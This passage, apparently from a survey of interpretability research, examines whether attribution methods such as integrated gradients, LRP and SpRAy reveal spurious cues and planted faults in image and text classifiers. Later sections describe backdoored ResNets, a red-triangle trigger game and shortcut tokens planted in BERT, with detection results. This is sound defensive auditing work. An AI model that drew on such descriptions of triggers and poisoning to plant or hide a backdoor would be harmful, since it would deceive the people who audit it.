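Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that attribution methods also fail on models that were not chosen to defeat them. For a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x with *a* drawn at random, they prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time, for a suitable baseline. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For changes within 10% of a feature's range, they tested how well each method could tell whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost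 every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

The image result is weaker evidence than it looks because each feature was a single pixel. An auditor normally asks about a whole watermark or object, and a method that ranks single pixels badly might still find the right region. The theorem, however, extends to groups of features.

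The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the plain gradient ignores the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, it can perfectly separate features that have an effect from features that don't. This is of limited use for audits because an auditor rarely cares about changes that small.

It also matters what an auditor takes an attribution to mean. In the three-model example, an attribution of 0 correctly indicates that the output is the same at 0 and at 2. If the auditor wants to know what happens when a feature is replaced by its baseline value, the theorem does not apply, because that value lies outside the neighbourhood. Integrated gradients can still give the wrong answer to this question when features interact. In the earlier example where the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, the second input has an attribution of 0, although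 setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

The remedy Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to ask the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, the auditor runs the model with many random values of that feature and checks whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount ε. If the output cannot change faster than *L* per unit of the feature, and the auditor tries *n* values in a range of size δ, the test never raises a false alarm and catches a real effect with probability at least

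1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

For a 1% change in output, a 5% change in the feature and *L* = 1, five runs give a 92% detection rate. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For the ten pixels of a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. That many are needed to find a response that occurs only in a small part of the range of possible values. An auditor who only wants to know whether removing the watermark changes the answer needs one extra run.

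*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows, with a proof checked in the language Lean, that when features nearly always vary together, a ranking of them cannot be both faithful to each model and stable across models. Training can produce equally accurate models, some of which rely more on one feature and some on the other, so a faithful ranking must change order from one model to another. An auditor can leave such features unranked against each other or give up stability. Giving up stability matters little to an auditor who has one fixed model and needs a ranking faithful to it, but that ranking may not carry over to the next version of the model, even if both versions score equally well on every test.

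### Maps that barely depend on the model

All of these arguments assume that an attribution at least depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could fit only by memorising them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. If a method produces the same map for both networks in either test, it cannot be explaining what the properly trained network learned.

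When layers of the model were made random, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed as they should, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, however many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues compare these maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a photograph without using a trained model.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input still produced maps in which a bird was visible after several blocks of the network's layers had random weights. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image stays visible in the map whatever the gradient is. The signs of the scores, however, lost all correlation with the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random. An auditor who looked only at the size of the scores could mistake a map from a randomized network for one from the trained network.

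Yona and Greenfeld (2021) dispute what the test shows, arguing in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that its result depends on the task. In a dataset of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the picture. Any reasonable map will highlight it, and a map from a random network may highlight it too, which isn't evidence against the method. They therefore built tasks in which the correct map should look different from a random network's. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one.

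This result rebuts the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model. It is weak support for using the method, because the comparison relies on looking at example maps and the method still discards negative signals. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that the test is too weak to separate good methods from bad.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. They prove that a map of pure noise scores extremely well on this measure, because two noisy maps are unrelated. The plain gradient is noisy, which may partly explain its good result.

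They also show that randomising the weights of the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, for example, no layer above them can respond to it either. Skip connections, which some networks have, also preserve behaviour by carrying activations past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, which has them, the logits before and after the weights of a late layer were randomised remained clearly correlated. An accurate map should therefore stay similar in these cases.

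Binder and colleagues then blurred the patches that each method scored highest in 1,000 photographs and measured how far the class score fell. The score fell much further with Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP than with the plain gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients, nearly the reverse of the order from the randomisation test. I don't think this vindicates Guided Backpropagation for audits.

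Blurring the main object in an ordinary photograph lowers the network's score almost regardless of what the network has learned, so a method that traces outlines should do well on this test. A harder test would use images where the network relies on a spurious cue in the background. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail check and applying it to signed scores. Integrated gradients passes this version of the check.

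### Sensitivity to things that are not there

A method can depend on the model and still point to the wrong part of the input. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built a dataset called BlockMNIST to show this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other holds a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information about the label.

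Shah and colleagues trained networks on images with a digit in one block and nothing informative in the other, with the digit sometimes on top and sometimes on the bottom. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the uninformative block left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks relied on the digit. But their gradients highlighted both blocks. When the researchers always put the digit on top and trained new networks, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

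They call this feature leakage. The gradient at one image picks up places where the deciding feature appears in other images. A small example shows why. Let *a* be the signal in the upper position and *b* the signal in the lower one, where exactly one of them is +1 or −1 and the other is 0, and let the score be

s = a + b.

At the input (1, 0), the score comes entirely from *a*, but the gradient is (1, 1) because a signal in the lower position would have counted just as much. Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. On a simplified version of their data, there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large at every position where the signal can occur and zero everywhere else.

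This gradient correctly measures the model's sensitivity, but it doesn't show what decided this particular answer. Leakage can even help an auditor who is looking for spurious cues. If a pneumonia classifier's gradient is large in the corner of an X-ray that has no metal token, the classifier may be responding to tokens that appear there on other scans. It would be wrong, though, to conclude that this patient's diagnosis rested on that corner.

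Shah and colleagues also tested gradients on ordinary image datasets. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, then trained one new network on the highest-ranked pixels and another on the lowest-ranked. If large gradients mark the informative pixels, the first network should be more accurate. This held for a simple network trained on photographs of house numbers. With standard ResNets on two datasets of everyday objects, the first network was less accurate whenever the new networks were given fewer than 40% of the pixels. But this test measures how much a new network can learn from the pixels, and the original network may have used different ones. BlockMNIST is stronger evidence because its labels depend on a known part of the image.

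Both problems largely disappeared in networks given adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Their gradients highlighted the digit and suppressed the other block. But an auditor seldom chooses how a model was trained, and retraining it this way would produce a different model, which might not have the behaviour under investigation.

Sometimes an attribution is right about the model, but people mistake it for a claim about the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many methods, including gradients, LRP and integrated gradients, that give importance to suppressor variables. These have no statistical association with the correct answer but help the model cancel out noise. Suppose an X-ray measurement equals the extent of disease plus the scanner's exposure, and a second records the exposure alone. The best model subtracts the second from the first,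 so its gradient is (1, −1). The model does depend on exposure, which is unrelated to disease, but only to correct the first measurement, so an auditor would be mistaken to report it as a spurious cue.

### Networks whose rule is known in advance

When an attribution looks wrong, either the method has failed or the model has learned something strange. Some researchers avoid this ambiguity by setting a network's weights by hand, so they know what rule it follows before they test the attribution method.

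Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, did this with LSTMs, an older type of language network that reads a text one token at a time. Two of the four networks determined whether a string of letters contained *a* followed at some point by *b*, or one of three similar pairs. One kept counts of the letters and pairs, while the other worked as a state machine, moving between a fixed set of states as it read. Both gave the same answer for every string.

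Hao then deleted letters in the order each attribution method ranked them, recomputing the scores each time, until no pair was left. The table gives the average percentage of the string that had to be deleted, so lower is better.

| Order of deletion | Counting network | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Blanking one letter at a time | 61.8 | 52.6 |
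| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Random | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |

Integrated gradients was close to perfect on the counting network but practically no better than chance on the state machine. On the state machine, most of the other methods gave a non-zero score only to the last letter of the string. An auditor who knew only the two networks' answers could not tell which kind of network they had. The plain gradient did poorly partly because Hao added up the signed derivatives for each letter, which can cancel.

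Blanking letters did best on the state machine, but it too can miss letters the model depends on. In the string *aacb*, removing either *a* leaves the other to pair with *b*, so blanking one letter at a time gives both *a*s a score of zero on the counting network. Auditors who delete parts of an input need to delete some of them together.

Every gradient method, including integrated gradients, gave zero scores on a fourth network, which predicted closing brackets, because its units were so heavily saturated. Integrated gradients probably failed because the steep part of the path was so short that none of the sampled points fell on it. Checking completeness would expose this error.

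In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to real molecules. They built 14 networks by hand, each detecting one arrangement of atoms, and checked them on millions of molecules without finding an error. An attribution method gets a perfect result for a network if it scores every atom in the arrangement above every other atom, in every molecule that contains the arrangement.

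The results depended heavily on the network's last step, which combines the evidence from all the atoms. In one version, this step took the largest value at any atom. The plain gradient and gradient times input did fairly well with this version, although they credited only one copy of the arrangement when a molecule had several. In the other version, the output levelled off at 1 once the network had found the arrangement. Both methods did very badly here because the gradient was zero. Integrated gradients did better than with the first version and was perfect for 11 of the 14 networks. For one of the remaining three it failed on about 15% of molecules, and for another on two molecules.

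Matuszek and colleagues traced these last failures to particular atoms that never affected the final answer but received credit anyway. A network with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, can reproduce the effect:

s = 1 − ReLU(1 − a(1 + b)).

When *a* is 0 or 1, the network's score equals *a*, whatever *b* is. But integrated gradients moves both inputs gradually from 0 to 1, and along the way *b* makes the score rise faster before it levels off at 1. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), *a* gets an attribution of about 0.81 and *b* about 0.19. The network s = a gives the same answer on every possible input, but its attributions are 1 and 0.

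For one of their arrangements, Matuszek and colleagues built two networks that made identical predictions on real molecules. Integrated gradients was perfect on one but spread credit across unrelated atoms on the other. Both gradients and integrated gradients depend on what a network computes at points between real inputs, such as half an atom or a point between two tokens, and the network's behaviour on real inputs does not determine what it computes there.

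These failures are probably worse in hand-built networks because their units switch fully on or off, while units in trained networks often respond by degrees. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their results to rank methods, and they leave open how often the failures occur in trained networks.

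## Do gradients show that an image classifier relies on something it should not?

Attributions can mislead, but they have exposed real faults in image classifiers. In the two best-known cases, attribution maps highlighted a suspicious part of the image, and other evidence then confirmed the fault. Results have been less encouraging in experiments with planted faults, where they depend largely on whether the auditor already has images that contain the planted cue.

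### A copyright tag on pictures of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. A Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises the local patterns in an image as one long vector and applies a linear model to it. For horses, the network had an average precision of 81.6 out of 100 and the Fisher vector classifier 80.5, so the test scores gave no reason to distrust either.

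In their LRP maps, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's was concentrated on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues then looked through the dataset and found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Researchers had used the dataset for almost a decade without noticing them.

Two edits confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. Removing the tag from a horse picture stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, but hardly changed the network's output. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car made the Fisher vector classifier label the car a horse. The map showed which corner to edit, but the edits are stronger evidence because they change only the tag and measure the effect on the output.

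The case supports gradients less than its fame suggests, because the faulty classifier was not a neural network and LRP is not a plain gradient. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two methods on networks trained to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. As the networks learned to dig tunnels through the sides of the wall, LRP assigned more and more relevance to the tunnels, while the plain gradient assigned them none. The gradient was also larger around the ball than on it, since it measures where a change would affect the score most.

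### Sorting thousands of maps into groups

Nobody can study the attribution map of every image in a large dataset, and studying a few is not enough because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, individual maps cannot show that a model consistently avoids a spurious cue. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions.) Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by their attribution maps.

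SpRAy starts by computing an LRP map for every image of interest, usually all those of one class, and shrinking the maps to the same small size. It then measures how similar each pair of maps is. The 2026 reproducibility study uses

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where hᵢ and hⱼ are two maps written as lists of numbers and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With σ = 1, maps at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and maps at a distance of 3 have a similarity of 0.01. A standard method called spectral clustering uses these similarities to divide the maps into groups. It computes the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarities, and a large gap between two successive eigenvalues indicates that the maps fall into well-separated groups. A person then looks at examples from each group and decides whether the model has a legitimate reason to treat them as it does.

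SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures into four groups. In one group the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another it lay on hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The other two groups showed the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones.

SpRAy also found an unsuspected fault in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded other images by repeating their border pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they earlier looked through the network's maps for all 20 classes by hand. When they changed the padding method, the network's output for aeroplanes changed strongly.

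The padding is good evidence that attributions can reveal an unsuspected cue, but that cue was in many of the images the researchers were studying, and it stayed at the edges. SpRAy compares maps position by position, which is probably why the copyright tag formed two groups instead of one. A cue that appeared in a different place in every image might not form a group at all. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts the method for larger-scale use by plotting an intermediate result of the clustering in two dimensions, so people can see how the maps group together.

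### Hospital markings on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported classifiers that detected the disease accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined such systems with attribution methods and concluded that they relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. According to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, these factors included image borders, annotations, and the markers radiographers place on a scan to distinguish left from right. DeGrave and colleagues trace the problem to how developers collected the training data. If the positive and negative scans come from different hospitals, for instance, a classifier can succeed by recognising the hospital, much as the pneumonia classifier did.

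Two further kinds of evidence supported this conclusion. First, the systems did badly on scans from new hospitals, as expected if they had learned markings specific to the old ones. Second, *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports that DeGrave and colleagues also used generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. Such a network can learn to redraw an image of one class to look like another, and the parts it changes show how the two classes differ in the data.

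A fall in accuracy at a new hospital could have other causes, such as different patients or equipment, so it does not by itself show that the model relied on the markings. Good accuracy there does not rule out such reliance either. DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing on external data is not enough, and one reason is that the new hospital's scans may contain the same cue.

Some medical studies have inspected saliency maps without testing whether the highlighted regions affected the prediction. Young, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, trained 30 networks to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. On average, a network had an 85% chance of scoring a random melanoma above a random mole. They applied Grad-CAM and a version of SHAP to equally accurate networks and found that the maps differed considerably from one network to another. One network misclassified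 a melanoma with over 99% confidence, and its map highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. Young and colleagues concluded that this network had learned a spurious correlation, which is plausible, but they did not edit the corners to see whether the prediction changed.

*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* draws a more cautious conclusion from similar evidence. Its gradient maps highlighted the lungs but also heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations, which the paper describes as only possible signs of a spurious cue. This caution is justified because an attribution method can highlight an object that the model does not rely on.

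### When the auditor knows the cue

Experimenters must know that a model relies on a spurious cue before they can measure how well attributions reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a dataset onto a picture of sky and every dog onto a picture of a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. Given backgrounds with no animals in them, the network classified sky as "bird" and bamboo as "dog" with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

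They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that put all the importance on the background. Their measure was structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and almost 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, with integrated gradients scoring highest. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.1.

A second comparison gave scores between 0.78 and 0.98, but it was more lenient. Adebayo and colleagues weighted the ideal map by the attribution of the background without the animal. A method could therefore score well by giving the background the same pattern of importance whether or not an animal stood in front of it. VarGrad, one of the two methods that scored low in the first comparison, rose from 0.075 to 0.98. The first comparison is better evidence that most of the methods put importance on the background.

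People did not make full use of this information. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog breed classifier. They saw images, the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale.

| Attribution method | Median rating, normal model | Median rating, model using the background |
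|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

Most participants noticed that the faulty model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Those who saw integrated gradients gave both models the same median rating, although this method had come closest to the ideal map. Participants rated a model trained on wrong labels much lower, with medians of 1 or 2, but they mostly based those ratings on its wrong predictions. An auditor looking for a spurious cue usually has no wrong predictions to use as evidence.

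### When the auditor does not know the cue

Adebayo and colleagues knew in advance that the background was the cue. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues later studied what happens when the auditor does not know the cue. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. In each dataset, they added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

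They first checked that each faulty model relied on its cue. They took cue-free images that the model had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how often the model switched to the cue's class. A model counted as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time. A normal model had to switch less than 10% of the time for every cue and every class.

Adebayo and colleagues next compared attribution maps by structural similarity. The table gives the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate the child's stage of development. As a rough guide, they treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

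| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model with tag present, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model with tag present, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal models, both with tag present | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Faulty and normal models, both without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

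The first row shows that an auditor who has images with the tag can see the tag in the faulty model's maps. But the second row shows that the normal model's maps also highlight the tag, although that model doesn't rely on it. In the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). An auditor who reported a fault whenever the tag was highlighted would often be wrong. Editing the tag out, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, would distinguish the two models.

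The last row shows the results when the auditor has no images with the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the fault in this case. The Guided Backpropagation scores support this directly, since its maps for the two models are very similar. The other methods' maps differ more, but two normal models trained separately would also give somewhat different maps. A score of 0.37 therefore does not show that anything is wrong, or that a hospital tag is responsible.

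Even an auditor who knew about the blurred background had trouble finding it. A map can outline a tag because a tag has edges and a definite position. Blur is a property of a whole region, so highlighting the region doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the blur or on some other property of that region.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. In both groups, participants who saw no explanation of the model gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5, and those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it 3, which is lower but not a rejection. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user names, rejected the model, with a median rating of 2. SmoothGrad was the only attribution method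 in the study, so other attribution methods might do better or worse.

SpRAy could find the padding cue, which nobody suspected, because the aeroplane pictures contained the padding and the maps could highlight it. The auditor in the last row of the table has only images without the tag, which is why these results seem to conflict with SpRAy's. An auditor with the developer's training data is therefore in a much better position than one with a clean test set, even if neither knows what to look for.

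### Detecting a faulty model and localising the inputs that reveal it

Denain and Steinhardt distinguished detection, which means telling that a model is abnormal, from localisation, by which they mean finding the inputs on which it behaves abnormally. They tested both on ResNet-50 networks trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

Twelve reference models had the same training except for the random seed. Another 24 models had something wrong with them, or at least unusual about them. Ten of these differed starkly from the references, and most were noticeably less accurate on ordinary images. Three had trained on noisy images, six on images altered to cause mistakes, and one on images with their textures replaced. The other 14 had subtler faults:

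- Six had backdoors, and were almost always wrong on images with the trigger.
- Four had trained on images of which 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% had the number of the correct class printed in the corner.
- Three had never seen any images from one of the classes.
- One had trained on images with blurred faces.

Denain and Steinhardt applied four attribution methods to the models. They also tried Caricatures, a method that generates an image to show what a layer of the network responds to in a photograph. To judge whether a map was unusual, they computed an anomaly score:

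A = (average distance from the model's map to the 12 reference maps) / (average distance between two reference maps).

The distance roughly matches how different two images look to people. If the reference maps for a photograph differ from one another by 0.2 on average, and the suspect model's map differs from them by 0.3, the score is 1.5. A score near 1 means the suspect model's map differs from the references about as much as they differ from each other.

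For detection, they averaged the anomaly scores over 50 ordinary photographs and flagged a model if its average exceeded that of every reference model. For localisation, they mixed 40 ordinary images with 40 on which the model was known to behave abnormally, such as images with the trigger, and ranked all 80 by anomaly score. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random abnormal image scores higher than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%, and with so few images, anything between 40% and 60% could be chance.

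Integrated gradients and Caricatures flagged all ten starkly different models, and the other methods missed only one. Ordinary accuracy tests would have raised suspicion about most of them anyway. For the subtler faults, the table gives the number of models flagged, followed by the range of AUROCs.

| Method | Backdoor | Class number in corner | Missing class | Blurred faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
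| Integrated gradients | 1 of 6; 94–99% | 4 of 4; 42–85% | 0 of 3; 46–61% | 0 of 1; 85% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 of 6; 100% | 2 of 4; 69–80% | 0 of 3; 43–69% | 0 of 1; 87% |
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 6; 95–99% | 1 of 4; 53–55% | 0 of 3; 58–81% | 0 of 1; 76% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 of 6; 96–100% | 1 of 4; 51–70% | 0 of 3; 40–74% | 0 of 1; 79% |
| Caricatures | 6 of 6; 37–93% | 1 of 4; 39–77% | 0 of 3; 32–67% | 0 of 1; 28–82% |

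Integrated gradients flagged only 17% of the backdoored models. Even that is weak evidence, because another normal model would score above the twelve normal models used for comparison about one time in 13 by chance. But the same method almost perfectly separated images with the trigger from images without it.

The two results are compatible because the tests used different images. The 50 photographs in the detection test did not contain the trigger, and a backdoored model behaves much like a normal one on such photographs, so its maps look normal too. The localisation test used 40 images with the trigger. Real data might contain a few triggered images, but a small sample would probably miss them. If one photograph in a thousand had the trigger, a random sample of 50 would contain none 95% of the time. Even if the sample included one triggered image, averaging would dilute its effect.

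A high localisation score is therefore useful only to an auditor who can already get triggered images. For example, a company might have a log of a deployed model's inputs and want to know which of them set off a backdoor. The anomaly score could work well there, provided the company also had a set of normal models for comparison.

Integrated gradients flagged all four models trained with class numbers, a better result than for the backdoors, even though the 50 photographs had no numbers in the corner. The leakage that Shah and colleagues demonstrated, in which a gradient highlights places where a cue appears in other images, may explain this. If a model is sensitive to the corner even when the number is absent, its maps will look unusual on every image.

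This could also explain a result that surprised Denain and Steinhardt. The AUROC for integrated gradients was between 77% and 85% for three of these models, but only 42% for the one whose training images all contained a number. That model therefore probably behaved as abnormally on ordinary photographs as on numbered ones, so a localisation test would have had no difference to detect.

Caricatures showed the opposite pattern from integrated gradients on backdoors, flagging all six models but identifying triggered images poorly in most layers. Backdoor training had evidently changed how the networks processed ordinary photographs, and attributions mostly did not show this change. However, half of these backdoors came from altering 30% to 50% of the training images, and an attacker who altered fewer might leave a fainter trace.

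No method flagged the models with a missing class or the one trained on blurred faces. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that removing one class hardly changes the features a network learns, because other classes share them. The results change slightly with other measures of the distance between maps. With two alternative measures, Guided Backpropagation flagged one of the three models with a missing class, and with one of those measures, Caricatures from a single layer flagged the blurred-face model.

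Denain and Steinhardt designed both tests to be easy, so the failures are more informative than the successes. Their reference models differed only in random seed, which makes a faulty model stand out more than it would among models with different designs and training. An auditor of a large new model may have no normal versions to compare it with.

Localisation can also mean finding where in an image the trigger lies, which is what an auditor usually wants from an attribution map. Denain and Steinhardt describe how Casper, Li and colleagues tested this on planted triggers in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). Most attribution methods found the approximate position, but they did not beat a simple baseline. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) had earlier tested seven methods on more sophisticated backdoors, and most failed to find the trigger. Both tests used images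 that already contained the trigger.

Casper and colleagues argue that this dependence on data helps explain why interpretability tools have found comparatively few previously unknown faults. Many of the tools analyse a model's behaviour on a particular dataset, so they can't show how it responds to features the dataset lacks. This explains the missed backdoors well, but it doesn't explain the failures on missing classes, because the methods mostly failed there even when given images from the missing class.

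### Medical models in 2025

More recent work on medical models uses attributions as one step in a longer process. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) searched for spurious cues in networks trained on skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. The networks included vision transformers and older designs. In skin photographs, for instance, band-aids appear mostly next to harmless moles, so a network may learn to treat a band-aid as evidence against cancer.

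The process begins with software that picks out images with unusual attributions, or unusual features inside the network. Developers and medical experts decide which of these reflect a spurious cue. From the confirmed examples, the software computes a direction **h** in the activations of one layer that represents the cue, and scores every other image *x* by

s = **h** · **a**(x),

where **a**(x) is the list of that layer's activations. The experts check the highest-scoring images, correct the labels, and repeat the calculation. LRP then traces the score *s* back to the pixels and outlines the band-aid. Finally, the developers modify the network so that it stops using the cue, and test it again. Pahde and colleagues found and reduced the effects of both planted cues and cues that were already in the data.

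In the outlining step, LRP explains the cue's score, not the diagnosis. The outline shows where the band-aid is, which saves experts from marking it by hand. But a network can represent a band-aid without using it to diagnose cancer. Evidence of reliance has to come from the diagnosis itself, such as whether it changes when the band-aid does. Pahde and colleagues also point out that some cues, such as slight differences in colour or brightness between scanners, have no outline. These pose the same difficulty as the blurred backgrounds.

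### Choosing between two models

Another recent test gave auditors a normal model to compare with the faulty one. Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) organised a game between two teams in *Who's the Evil Twin?* (listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*). One team trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. One model in each pair was normal, and the other had a backdoor that made it classify images with a small red triangle in the top left corner as trucks. The team had put the triangle on 20% of the backdoored model's training images. The two models' accuracy on clean images differed by only 0.4% on average, and the trigger worked about 90% of the time.

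The other team had to say which model had the backdoor. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, numerical error | 11 of 15 |
| Integrated gradients, deleting the top-ranked pixels | 8 of 15 |
| Adversarial attack, all classes | 82% of 50 pairs |
| Adversarial attack, trucks only | 100% of 50 pairs |

The best result with integrated gradients, 11 of 15 correct, is less impressive than it looks. The auditors chose the model with the higher "average difference error", apparently the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in score it should equal. If so, they were using a by-product of the calculation and ignoring which pixels had high scores. Guessing would get at least 11 of 15 right about 6% of the time, and the auditors tried several ways of using the method. When they instead deleted the highest-ranked pixels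 and measured how quickly the correct class lost probability, they did no better than chance.

They also looked at attributions for an image that contained the triangle. In the pair of maps they show, the top left corner scored highest in both models, though the scores were larger in the backdoored model. This is one example, but it fits the earlier finding that a normal model's map can highlight a cue the model does not rely on.

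For the adversarial attack, the auditors used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, in whichever direction the gradient indicates should raise the score of a chosen class. They tried 15 sizes of change and measured how close each model came to predicting that class. They guessed that the model that was easier to push toward that class had the backdoor.

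When the auditors averaged over all ten classes, this correctly identified the backdoored model in 82% of pairs. The other team then hinted that trucks were over-represented in the altered training data. When the auditors measured only how easily each model could be pushed towards "truck", they identified the backdoored model in every pair. Training on the triangle had presumably made it easier to push the model towards "truck" from other images, even with changes that looked nothing like a triangle.

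The attack could therefore start from clean images, whereas the attributions in Denain and Steinhardt's detection test mostly could not detect backdoors from such images. However, the auditors had a normal twin for every suspect model, and they also needed to know the payload to get the perfect score. Even then, the attack did not reveal the trigger. Balappanawar and colleagues examined the changes it had made to the images and found no recognisable pattern, in the red channel or elsewhere, that resembled the triangle.

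## Do gradients show which rule a language model is following?

Attributions are easier to score on text than on photographs. Somebody has to outline the patch that a planted cue covers in a photograph, but a planted word is a single token, so it is enough to check whether the method ranks that token first. Researchers have used this to test whether gradients reveal spurious cues in text classifiers and, more recently, hidden decision rules in language models.

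### Planted shortcuts in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted spurious cues in two kinds of classifier, an LSTM and BERT, an early transformer. They used three datasets: single sentences from film reviews, full reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The cues, which they call shortcuts, consisted of made-up tokens that never occur in the original text, and came in three types:

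- **Single token:** the token #0 means that the label is 0, and #1 means that it is 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The two-token types imitate shortcuts that classifiers learn from real data. For example, some sentiment classifiers rely on phrases such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. A "3" elsewhere doesn't indicate a bad review.

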